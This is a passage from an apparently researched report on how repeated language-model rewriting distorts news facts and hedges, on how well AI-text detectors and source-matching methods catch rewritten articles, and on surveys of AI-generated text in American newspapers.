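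Chains are stable at low temperature because a model that always picks the most likely word gives the same output for the same input, so once a text recurs, the chain repeats itself forever. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen 2.5 7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". From the same sentence, Llama 3.1 8B settled into alternating between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". It never went back to "We", so a chain can be stable and still differ from its source.

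Low temperature also does not protect every part of the meaning. When Belem and colleagues had models always pick the most likely word, rewrites changed a claim's certainty 9 to 20 percent more often, depending on the model, and most of the extra changes made claims firmer. Those were single rewrites of scientific and medical sentences, so this does not contradict the results from the French chains. But an operator who lowers the temperature to keep the facts may lose more hedges.

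Mohamed and colleagues also used 30 of the articles to compare a bare request to translate with two more detailed prompts, the strictest of which forbade adding, omitting or modifying any detail. The translations kept more facts as the prompts got stricter. A rewriting pipeline can use the same instruction, although it has to change the wording enough to pass as a new article.

### Newer models

A strong model loses almost nothing when it only has to pass information on. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote short work briefs containing twelve invented facts each and had models pass them on six times. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept at least 97 percent of the facts in every message format, and all of them when instructed to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model small enough to run on a home computer, kept between 61 and 82 percent.

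Zeng also planted an error by replacing one person's name with another halfway through the small model's chains. Three steps later, the wrong name remained in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. It survived about as often as correct names did, since nothing in the text showed that it was wrong.

The briefs are much easier than news rewriting, because the models could repeat them almost word for word. Zeng argues that a chain collapses only when the model is weak or has to transform the content. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested strong models on transforming content. A model edited a document and then had to undo the edit, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and then merging them. After 20 such steps, three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted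 25 percent of the content on average. The average across all 19 models was 50 percent.

Scores on short chains did not predict scores on long ones. After two steps, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same, 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100. After 20 steps, GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1. Experiments on a single rewrite may therefore rank models wrongly for use in a chain.

In a third study, *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news article about a city's $4.7 million plan to renovate its libraries and had Gemini 3 Flash pass it on 100 times. Of the 26 details they tracked, about two-thirds disappeared in the first 20 steps. The loss then almost stopped, and an average of 8.8 details remained at the end. They told the model to share "the important parts", which encourages cutting, and the article shrank to about 50 words. A pipeline designed to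 produce full-length articles would probably lose fewer details.

The table gives the constant survival rate per step that would produce each result. The studies measured content differently, so the comparison is rough.

| Study | Model and task | Steps | Content left | Implied survival per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | GPT-3.5, restyling news | 8 | Under 60% | At most 94% |
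| Zeng | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, passing on a brief | 6 | 61–82% | 92–97% |
| Zeng | DeepSeek V4 Flash, passing on a brief | 6 | 97–100% | Over 99% |
| Laban and colleagues | Three leading models, editing and undoing | 20 | 75% | 98.6% |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Gemini 3 Flash, sharing "the important parts" | 20 | About a third | 95% |

A constant survival rate fits the library article badly. If 95 percent of details survived each step, less than one of the 26 would remain after 100 steps, on average. Some details lasted much longer than others. The city's name survived in every chain, and sums of money usually survived too. Half of the remaining hedges disappeared at each step, and quotations lasted only one to three steps.

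Differences in survival rate between facts matter little in a short chain if the rates are close together. If half of the 20 facts in the example had a survival rate of 0.99 per rewrite and the other half 0.95, 15.0 would remain after ten rewrites, compared with 14.7 if all the rates were equal. After 50 rewrites the gap would be larger, 6.8 against 4.4, because most of the remaining facts would be those with the higher rate.

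Readers learned less from the rewritten article. About 200 people read either the original library article or a version from the end of a chain. On four factual questions, those who read the original averaged 81 percent correct, and those who read the rewrite averaged 42 percent. Only 1 percent of the second group could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan, so the rewriting had removed the dissent as well as other details.

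### Where a chain settles

In a chain of rewrites, some properties of a text move towards a fixed point, whatever the text was like at the start. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) call this point an attractor in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They had six models process 20 human-written texts for 50 steps, told to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured each text's toxicity (how rude or abusive it was), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

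To find an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

$$y_{50}=I+s\,y_0$$

Here $y_0$ is the value at the start, $y_{50}$ the value after 50 steps, and *I* and *s* are the line's intercept and slope. If *s* is 0.1, a tenth of the initial difference between two texts remains after 50 steps. Applying the same formula repeatedly leads to the fixed point $I/(1-s)$, and the strength of the pull toward it is $1-s$. Every combination of model, task and property had a fixed point, but any slope between −1 and 1 produces one, so the strength is more informative.

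Toxicity had the strongest attractor and fell quickly to nearly zero. Positivity changed little when the models only rephrased. The models did not converge on a common length, since GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts and GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B lengthened them. Attractors were weakest for rephrasing, the task closest to news rewriting, and strongest when models continued the text.

Repeated rewriting can also bring texts to a similar level of certainty. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hedged to "mathematical fact". The versions scored from 2.4 to 7.2 out of 10 for assertiveness. After 100 steps of rewriting, all ten scored close to 4.4. This is good evidence for the default register that the single-rewrite experiments suggested, at least for this model and prompt. Readers also rated the final versions as more credible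 than the originals, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale for the hedged text and 0.9 for the assertive text.

How soon certainty stops changing under repeated paraphrasing depends on the text. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. The certainty of scientific findings changed mostly in the first paraphrase, but sentences from radiology reports kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five, while the share that became less certain stayed about the same. The radiology sentences contained three times as many words expressing doubt as the scientific findings, so the model still had some to remove in later rounds. Crime reporting is also full of phrases like "allegedly" and "police said", and may behave more like the radiology reports.

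The last instruction in a chain can matter more than all the earlier ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran an angry post about changing jobs through chains of rewrites, and anger was still the main emotion in 94 percent of chains after 100 steps. When they then told the model to write the post for a human reader, the share fell to 59 percent in one step, and most of the remaining posts became hopeful.

### Chains and stars

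In a star, every site rewrites the same original, so one site's error does not affect the others. The hypothetical 20-fact article shows the difference for ten sites, again with a survival rate of 0.97.

| | Star | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of facts per version | 19.4 | 17.0 |
| Facts in the tenth version | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Chance that a given fact is missing from all ten | Almost zero | 3% |

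The last row matters most for reconstructing the story. In a chain, a fact lost in the first rewrite is missing from all ten versions. An error introduced in the second rewrite will typically appear in nine of the ten, so choosing the majority version would preserve the error. In a star, the same error would probably appear in only one version, so comparing the ten would expose it.

The figures for the star assume that the sites make independent mistakes. If the sites use the same model with similar prompts, many of them may remove the same "may" or the same attribution, and the majority version will also be wrong. A star therefore preserves names and dates better than certainty and tone, which models tend to change in the same direction.

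Real networks also branch and merge. A pipeline that combines several sources, as Prism's did, can restore a fact that one source lost, but it can also add errors from every source. Perez and colleagues tested only unbranched chains and suggest studying networks in later work.

### How deep real chains run

None of these experiments measured how many times real news stories are rewritten in succession. The documented cases, such as DCWeekly's rewrites of Fox News, mostly involve a single machine rewrite. But investigators confirm a case by matching a rewrite with its source, which gets harder with each rewrite, so they would tend to miss long chains.

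Longer chains could form easily. An operator who adds a rewriting site to a pipeline's feeds creates a second link, perhaps without knowing it. An operator looking for popular stories on Google News could have picked up Brown Brothers' articles. A site that publishes every hour could add a link within an hour, so a chain of ten links could form in a day. Several people may also have rewritten the story before the first automated rewrite.

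If real chains are only two or three rewrites long, they will do limited damage to the basic facts. At a survival rate of 0.97 per rewrite, 18 or 19 of the 20 facts would remain after three rewrites. If hedges disappeared as fast as they did in the library article, only about one in eight would remain.

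## Tests of methods for detecting rewritten news

In a rewritten article, a model chooses the words, but the facts come from someone else's report. An AI-text detector estimates whether a model wrote a text by examining only the words. Finding the original report requires a program that compares articles with one another. The two methods can give opposite results for the same page. DCWeekly's early word-for-word copies of RT articles would probably have passed an AI-text detector, but any comparison with RT would have exposed them.

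### Classifiers trained on examples

Most commercial detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text. One of the best known is Pangram, which NewsGuard uses for its list of content farms. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that the company trains it on human texts paired with closely matching machine-written ones. Subject matter therefore does little to distinguish the two, so the classifier has to rely on style. The *Pangram Text Technical Report* (2024) describes the next step, hard negative mining, in which the developers add only examples that are increasingly difficult to classify after the first round of training.

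Anyone can download open Pangram, a smaller version built on a Llama 3.2 model. It sorts English text into human, AI-edited and AI-generated.

A classifier works best on styles that resemble its training examples, so it can miss text from new models. In May 2026 Pangram acknowledged that, before its latest update, its detector had labeled some text from newly released models as human.

### Perplexity ratios

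Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It starts from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's words are according to a language model. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly choose probable words. Binoculars divides this measure by a second one:

$$B=\frac{-\sum_i \log p_i(w_i)}{-\sum_i\sum_v q_i(v)\,\log p_i(v)}$$

Here $w_i$ is the text's *i*-th word, and $p_i(v)$ and $q_i(v)$ are the probabilities that two closely related models assign to the word *v* at position *i*. The numerator measures how improbable the actual words are under the first model, and the denominator is the value expected if the second model had generated them. A low ratio suggests machine-written text. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2026) found a median of about 1.0 for human texts and set the threshold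 between human and machine texts at 0.901.

The prompt in a news-rewriting pipeline contains a whole article, with names and events that no model could have predicted. The detector receives only the output, where those names look improbable and therefore human-written. The division corrects for at least part of this effect, because an unusual subject also raises the denominator.

Outsiders do not always know which method a commercial product uses. Epoch AI, a research group, describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies across a text, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use* describes it as a neural classifier.

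### Error rates on news

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is the most relevant independent test of commercial detectors. Its 1,992 human texts, all written before 2020, include 300 CC-News articles. Four models produced a counterpart to each text, under instructions to reflect its substance and structure without repeating its language. These instructions are close to those used in automated news rewriting.

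The table gives the results for news as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random machine-written article above a random human one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | Lowest of the four models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |
| Originality.ai | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| GPTZero | 0.9867 | 0.9950 |
| RoBERTa | 0.3957 | 0.4708 |

RoBERTa, an open-source classifier trained on the output of the 2019 model GPT-2, usually gave the human article the higher score, which can happen when a detector isn't updated.

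Smaller tests gave similar results for the commercial products. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human-written and 200 machine-written texts. But only 50 of the human texts were news articles, and a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of human news would have about an 8 percent chance of getting all 50 right. In *Pangram 3.1*, Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test of the company's own product, which wrongly flagged 0.07 percent of 100,119 news texts in several languages, or about 70 articles.

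Two good detectors can disagree on published articles of unknown origin. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero disagreed with 10 of the human labels and 108 of the AI labels. If GPTZero was right every time, 22 percent of Pangram's AI labels were wrong. Pangram's better record in controlled tests makes it more likely that GPTZero missed most of the 108 articles, but nobody knows how they were written.

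The open detectors do much worse on ordinary web pages than on test collections. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set open Pangram and Binoculars to flag 1 percent of human text in a benchmark, then ran both on more than a million English pages that Common Crawl had collected before 2022. The web contained almost no machine-written text at that time, so nearly every flag was an error.

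| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Bilingual | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Open Pangram's false positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them. A news site that puts the same boilerplate around every story could therefore have many articles wrongly flagged.

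The commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 pages sampled from the same period. The company claims one mistake in 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Two errors are too few to distinguish that rate from one in 10,000, but both are far below the open detectors' rates.

### Other languages and translations

Detectors miss more machine-written text in other languages than in English. On a benchmark that covers eight other languages and includes news, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71 percent of the machine-written text, open Pangram 36 percent and Binoculars 15 percent. Open Pangram and Binoculars each caught about 72 percent on an English benchmark. The machine-written text in the multilingual benchmark came from models of about 2023, so these figures may not hold for text from current models.

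Translated rewrites are even harder to assess. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram 4.1's model card, the company's description of the product and its limits, lists AI translations as out of scope. Pangram also found slightly more false positives with version 3.3 on human writing that had gone through Google Translate. Some of the French sites that Manach found publish translations, so a detector's result for those articles is weak evidence, whether it labels them AI or human.

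### Human reports in a model's words

Detectors work best on text written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Rewritten news combines a person's reporting with a model's wording, and the share of it that a detector flags depends on how much the model reworded.

Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IDEALENS*, ran Pangram 4 on several collections of human texts that models had edited. In a set of essays, it flagged 54.6 percent after minor corrections and 94.3 percent after a rewrite that kept the content. In another set, it flagged only 42.8 percent of paraphrases. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of lightly edited human abstracts, and GPTZero 38 to 49 percent. Neither misclassified any of the original abstracts, which date from 2013 to 2015. A flag therefore cannot show whether a reporter used a model to tidy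 their own story or a site used one to reword someone else's.

Visokay and colleagues also tested the open detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written together with current models, which typically supplied about three-quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94 percent of the texts and Binoculars 34 percent. Binoculars missed more than half of the texts that were over three-quarters machine-written, while the Pangram models flagged at least a quarter of the texts that were less than a quarter machine-written. Two surveys of the same news site could therefore report very different amounts of AI text if they used different detectors.

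Pangram and GPTZero can also return a verdict of "mixed", which seems suited to rewritten news but is less reliable than a verdict of "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. False positives were very rare when only "AI" verdicts counted as detections, but much more common when "mixed" verdicts counted too.

A detector can learn to distinguish degrees of AI involvement if its training examples include them. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had language models lightly edit 600 BBC articles, freely rewrite them, or write new articles from a short opening passage. Their classifier distinguished these three kinds of text and the original articles with 97 to 98 percent accuracy. However, its training text came from the same models and prompts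 as the test text, and a detector can't be matched in this way to a website whose models and prompts are unknown.

### Disguised text

Accuracy falls when someone has reworded the machine text again or asked the model to imitate a particular writer.

- A second and third rewording reduced the accuracy of Zhao and colleagues' classifier to 54 to 67 percent, where guessing would give about 25. Training on such texts restored it to 91 to 93 percent.
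- Shportko and Verbitsky found that paraphrasing cut the F1 score of Binoculars from 0.75 to 0.55, and that of a RoBERTa classifier from 0.76 to 0.66. They used only 201 paraphrased texts.
- Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages in which models imitated a particular author. Pangram missed 10 percent, GPTZero 11 percent and Originality.ai 18 percent. With a plain request the detectors missed almost nothing. The test contained blogs, fiction and scientific writing, but no news.

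Tests of detectors on text altered by commercial disguising tools give conflicting results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that detectors caught fewer than 4 percent of AI rewrites after disguise. Pangram reports that version 4 of its own detector caught 98.83 percent across 13 tools. Rajendhran and colleagues' results are closer to Pangram's, as they found that Pangram 4 lost an average of 4.9 percentage points under disguise and other attacks. The tools, the texts and probably the detector versions differ between these tests, so a single detection rate for disguised text would be misleading. Most commercial rewriting sites have little reason to pay for disguise, since Google's stated policy is to rank articles by quality however they were produced.

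### How many flags are right

> *This example is hypothetical.* A detector catches 90 percent of machine-written articles and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written ones. It checks 10,000 articles from each of two groups of newspapers. In one group, 9 percent of articles are machine-written, and in the other, 1 percent.

| | 9% machine-written | 1% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written articles flagged | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 |
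| Human articles flagged | 91 of 9,100 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 48% |

The detector is the same in both columns. In the second, human articles outnumber the others so heavily that 1 percent of them is more than all the machine-written articles caught. If *s* is the detector's sensitivity (the share of machine text it catches), *f* its false positive rate and *π* the true share of machine text, then

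$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of about 72 percent and a false positive rate of 4.5 percent for open Pangram in English. At those rates, 61 percent of flags would be correct in the first group but only 14 percent in the second. Pangram 4 produced two false positives in 20,100 pages. At that rate, and with the example's sensitivity of 90 percent, about 99 percent of flags would be correct even in the second group. The false positive rate therefore matters far more than sensitivity when a flag is used to accuse an individual article.

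The same quantities can correct an estimate of how much machine text a collection contains. If a detector flags a share *F* of all articles, the true share is

$$\pi=\frac{F-f}{s-f}$$

*From Perceptions to Evidence* (Ozdemir, 2026) is the first measurement of AI rewriting in Turkish news. Ozdemir collected 1,800 articles that three large newspapers had published in 2021. ChatGPT rewrote or revised each one in the newspaper's own style, keeping the facts, quotations and length. Ozdemir then trained a Turkish language model to tell the two versions apart and reported an F1 score of 97.08 percent on 360 test articles.

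The classifier flagged 2.5 percent of about 3,600 articles from 2023 to 2026, which Ozdemir takes as the share that newsrooms had rewritten or revised with a language model. But the paper's test results are inconsistent. The listed precision (99.38 percent) and recall (98.78 percent) imply an F1 score of 99.1 percent and a false positive rate of about 0.6 percent, which would put the true share of rewritten news at about 1.9 percent. In the text, however, the F1 score is 97.08 percent, with equal precision and recall, which would mean a false positive rate of about 2.9 percent. At that rate, the classifier would flag more than 2.5 percent of articles even if no newsroom had used AI.

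The pattern over time fits the second possibility better. The flagged share was highest in 2023 and showed no upward trend, although AI tools became much more common in those years. The classifier had also learned the style of only one model, ChatGPT 5.2, which did not exist in 2023. Ozdemir acknowledges that the classifier's accuracy on the later articles cannot be measured without known labels for them.

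### Who had the ideas

In August 2026 Pangram labelled an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller in *The Wall Street Journal* as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". The editor responsible defended the article, saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own. Pangram could not check that claim, because it assesses wording.

Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to separate a document's ideas from its wording. They define the ideas as what the author decided to say, such as the claims, the events and their order. A language model first reduces the document to an outline, in which each item has a role and a short description. The outline of an opinion piece might list an account of a Treasury announcement, then an evaluation of the market's reaction. For training, another step paraphrases the outline so that little of the original wording remains.

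IdeaLens then learns to predict from the outline alone whether Pangram labelled the full document human or AI. The training data came from a million web documents of at least 500 words, none of which Pangram had labelled mixed. The researchers assumed that the ideas and words in each document came from the same author, human or AI. As a control, they trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels.

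They tested both on documents that a model had written from increasingly detailed human plans.

| The model's instructions | IdeaLens flags | Pangram 4 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Only a topic | 94.9% | 86% or more |
| A full outline of a human document | 6.8% | 92.4% |

ProseLens flagged 86.5 percent of the documents in the second row, so the difference comes from the outlines, not the training labels. When the outlines came from an AI, IdeaLens flagged more than 96 percent of the documents at every level of detail. In the opposite test, 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories. IdeaLens flagged 68 percent of the human-written stories, and Pangram 4 flagged 8 percent.

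If Pangram flags a news document and IdeaLens does not, that suggests a model has reworded human reporting. If both flag it, that suggests the model made up most of the story. On 12 collections of human texts that models had polished, paraphrased or rewritten, IdeaLens labelled 94.7 percent as human, compared with 43.8 percent for Pangram 4. Nobody has yet tested the two detectors together on real news-rewriting sites.

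Meaning drift could weaken IdeaLens. It tends to score a document as more human when it names sources readers could look up, and as more AI when its claims go beyond the evidence. Rewriting often removes attributions and makes claims firmer, so a badly distorted rewrite may look as if a model had invented the story. IdeaLens is also weaker on short texts, such as DCWeekly's 200-word rewrites.

IdeaLens has an advantage outside English because it can turn a document in any language into an English outline. In 24 languages, it flagged 95.3 percent of documents that a model had written from only a topic, and 0.7 percent of those written from a full human outline. Pangram 4 and ProseLens flagged only 45 to 62 percent of the documents written from a full human outline, compared with about 90 percent in English. Rewritten news in other languages may therefore often pass as human prose.

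### Matching an article to its source

None of these detectors can identify the report that a rewrite came from. Metales and colleagues' MinHash detector can identify the source of a reprint, but it missed all 200 rewrites by each of three models. Because of how it searches, lowering the similarity threshold a little would not help.

The detector takes 64 hash values from the first 2,000 characters of each article, which gives its estimate of the Jaccard similarity, *J*, a standard error of about 0.06 when *J* is 0.6. To choose which pairs to compare, the program uses locality-sensitive hashing. It splits the 64 values into groups and compares two articles only if at least one whole group matches. With 16 groups of four, for illustration, the probability of a comparison is

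$$P=1-(1-J^4)^{16}$$

*P* is over 99.9 percent at *J* = 0.81, the median for edited reprints, and 89 percent at the threshold of 0.6. At *J* = 0.05, a typical value for the rewrites, *P* is 0.01 percent, so the program would almost never compare a rewrite with its source.

Metales and colleagues ran the detector on a random sample of 200,000 English articles from CC-News, published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. It linked 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Of the 12,243 copy chains it found, 7,550 involved only two outlets and 165 involved more than ten.

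The researchers removed most of the boilerplate by deleting lines that occurred in at least 20 articles. This reduced the share of false links in their labelled sample from 18 to 3 percent, while the overall rate of copying stayed at 18.9 percent. The true rate was probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28 percent of the collection and so lacked many articles' copies.

All these articles predate commercial rewriting with language models, so the figure is a baseline for ordinary reprinting. Repeating the measurement on current news could be misleading. When DCWeekly stopped copying articles word for word and began rewriting Fox News stories, this detector would have shown a sharp drop in copying, even though the site was taking more material than before.

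### Comparing names and figures

Rewriting changes most of the words in a story but few of the names, dates and numbers. An independent reporter usually brings new ones, such as another witness or a different count. Metales and colleagues turned this into a test that they call entity novelty. A program extracts the set *E* of names, places, dates, amounts and quotations from each article, and the novelty of a later report *r* compared with an earlier report *o* is

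$$N(r\mid o)=\frac{|E(r)\setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

The test calculates the share of items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one, and classifies the later report as a copy if that share is below 0.4.

> *This example is invented.* The wire paragraph about the Pellworth cannery contains five such items: 40, Pellworth, Tarrow, Tuesday and six months ago. A rewrite that keeps four of them but moves the illness from Tuesday to Thursday has a novelty of 1/5, or 0.2, so the test classifies it as a copy. A second reporter visits the hospital and writes a story that mentions Pellworth, Tarrow and Tuesday, along with the hospital's name, a doctor and 12 patients still on the ward. That story's novelty is 3/6, or 0.5, so the test classifies it as independent.

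The test measures a text's origin, not its accuracy. A rewrite has a novelty of zero if its only change is from "may have caused" to "caused", or from "confirmed" to "denied".

The researchers compared the machine rewrites with 100 pairs of articles that two of them had independently judged to be separate reports of the same event. The test distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, depending on the model that did the rewriting. At the 0.4 threshold, it detected between 81 and 91 percent of the rewrites and wrongly flagged one of the 100 independent reports. Including quotations did not improve the test's performance, which depended entirely on names and figures.

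Comparing meaning directly is less reliable. When texts were compared using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, independent reports of an event scored nearly as similar to the original as the rewrites did. This is expected, since two good reports of the same fire should mean much the same thing. A simpler method that weights shared words by their rarity ranked the pairs as well as entity novelty did, but caught fewer rewrites at a 5 percent false alarm rate.

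Entity novelty is much worse at recognising human rewriting. The two researchers identified 63 real articles that shared a source, such as an agency story or press release, with another article. The test flagged only 11 of them, or 17 percent. Journalists who work from a wire story usually add new names and figures, which moves their articles over the threshold. The test therefore finds rewrites that add nothing, including many automated ones.

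The method would probably miss some automated rewrites too. The models in the experiment had instructions to keep every name and number. When the rewriter also invented details, the share caught fell from 91 to 74 percent. A pipeline that combines several reports, as Prism said its system did, could produce text with high novelty compared with each report. Exact matching would also fail for many translations, because "Tuesday" does not match "mardi".

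Large groups of rewrites are easier to find because each new article can match any earlier rewrite in the group as well as the original. Metales and colleagues produced ten rewrites of each of 20 articles, and the test missed 6 percent of the 200 rewrites. All the misses were in 3 of the 20 groups, so whether a rewrite is missed seems to depend more on the original article than on chance differences in wording.

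### What removing duplicates leaves behind

Deduplication based on shared wording changes the mixture of a training corpus as well as its size.

A hypothetical crawl contains an agency story, 50 edited reprints and 50 machine rewrites. The deduplication program finds 92 percent of the reprints and none of the rewrites, as in the experiment by Metales and colleagues. It deletes 46 reprints and leaves the agency story, 4 reprints and all 50 rewrites. The rewrites' share of the coverage rises from about half to 91 percent.

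Deduplication therefore removes the versions closest to the agency's wording and keeps those most likely to have drifted in meaning. A second pass with the entity-novelty test, at its 91 percent detection rate, would leave only four or five of the rewrites.

That pass would first require a program to find pairs of articles about the same event among billions of pages, because the test only compares articles that already resemble each other. It would also delete some independent reporting, about 1 percent by the best available estimate, though the true rate could be as high as 5 percent because the estimate is based on few examples. The test relies on correct publication dates, because it compares later reports with earlier ones. If the original publisher blocks the crawler, the earliest version in the archive may be a rewrite, and the program would keep it, along with its errors.

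### Watermarks and labelling rules

A watermark avoids some of this guesswork because the model's developer adds it when the text is generated. In text, it is usually a statistical pattern in word choice that software can look for later. Claude now adds a watermark to its text, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. A pattern in the wording can survive the text extraction that removes a badge such as Prism's, so it could help developers clean training data. This works only for text from models that add a watermark. CopyCop's operators, who probably run Llama models on their own servers, would have no reason to add one. A watermark also cannot show which report the text came from.

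Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text in a machine-readable way. It also requires anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that a machine generated or altered it. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties.

Both rules have exceptions. The marking duty does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the meaning of the text a user supplies. The provider of a rewriting tool could argue that this exception covers faithful rewrites, though it would not cover a rewrite with serious meaning drift. The disclosure duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Nota's Jorge Rodríguez looked over the rewritten stories and published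 them under his own name, so a site run that way in the EU might not have to label its stories.

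## Surveys of published news and web crawls

A detector of AI-generated text that misjudges individual articles can still give a useful estimate for a large collection if researchers know roughly how often it errs. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, several teams have used detectors this way on newspapers and on the web archives that supply training data. Their estimates include all text that a model wrote or edited, and no survey yet measures rewritten news separately.

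Hanley and Durumeric's *Machine-Made Media* (2024) was one of the first large attempts to measure machine-written news. They trained their own detector and ran it on more than 15 million articles from about 3,000 news sites. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the relative number of machine-written articles rose by 57 percent on mainstream sites and by 474 percent on misinformation sites, mostly because of smaller sites. These growth rates don't show how common such articles were, and the study ended five months after ChatGPT appeared.

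### American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a later survey, does measure the level. The researchers started with a list of 6,175 newspaper sites and kept the 1,528 that had a working RSS feed. Between 15 June and 15 September 2025 they collected 186,507 articles and ran them through Pangram, which labelled 5.2 percent as AI-generated and another 3.9 percent as mixed, meaning that only some passages looked human. Most later work quotes the total, 9.1 percent.

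False positives explain very few of Pangram's flags. It flagged five (0.1 percent) of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022. The researchers also tracked ten reporters whose recent work it had flagged repeatedly. It flagged almost nothing they wrote before ChatGPT's release and 40 percent of what they published in 2025, so their personal styles were not causing the flags.

Newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 had AI text in 1.7 percent of their articles, and smaller newspapers in 9.3 percent. The gap narrows to 5.0 and 8.5 percent when the figures are averaged by newspaper instead of by article. The median small newspaper had only 2.9 percent, because a minority of them publish a great deal of AI text. Ownership seems to matter. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, which own chains of local newspapers, were both above 15 percent, while the Hearst Corporation was below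 1 percent. The circulation figures mostly date from 2019 and cover just over half of the articles.

Detected AI use also varied by subject. It was highest for weather, at 27.7 percent, and much lower for crime and justice, at 5.2 percent. Advance Publications, which owns several large regional news sites, used AI in 81 percent of its weather articles and discloses this for some of them. Weather reports come from forecast data, so software that writes them isn't rewording another reporter's story. In *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of opinion pieces, compared with 0.7 percent of other articles. Many of the flagged pieces came from politicians, executives and other guests, who were presumably getting help with their own arguments rather than rewording news stories.

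The rate was highest in languages other than English, at 31.0 percent, compared with 8.0 percent in English. Spanish-language papers in the United States accounted for about four-fifths of the flagged articles. To test whether Pangram mistakes machine translation for machine writing, the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation more often changed Pangram's label from AI to human than the reverse. In Spanish, 32 articles changed from AI to human and four from human to AI. Plain translation of human reports therefore doesn't explain the 31 percent, at least with that model. A newsroom that asks a chatbot to turn an English report into a Spanish article may get a rewrite as well as a translation. That would fit the result, but the researchers did not examine how the articles were made.

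The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure of AI use in only seven. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two banned it.

The sample consists of newspapers, so it leaves out most of the content farms on NewsGuard's list. It does include at least one, the *Argonaut*, whose articles all turned out to be AI-generated and credited to invented reporters.

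### Errors in the flagged articles

The same researchers checked 200 articles by hand for hallucinations, which they define as fluent text that is factually wrong or unfaithful to its source. Pangram had labelled 100 of the articles AI-generated and 100 human. The researchers found at least one hallucination in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and in five of those labelled human, which is the 8.2-fold difference the paper reports.

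Some of the errors resemble those on the rewriting sites. An article in the *LA Sentinel* said that 52 percent of adult American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the true figure is 19 percent. The *Suncoast News* quoted speakers at a county board meeting, but most of the quotations do not appear in the transcript, and many are paraphrases in quotation marks. Poynter found the same fault at Nota. *The Advocate-Messenger* said that it printed five days a week, when it printed two.

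The difference between 41 and five is far too large to be chance, but with only five faulty human articles, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 20. The paper also does not describe matching the two groups by newspaper or subject. If AI articles come disproportionately from newspapers with fewer editors to catch mistakes, some of the gap is due to the newspapers, not the software. The 41 percent applies only to articles labelled fully AI-generated, since nobody checked the mixed ones.

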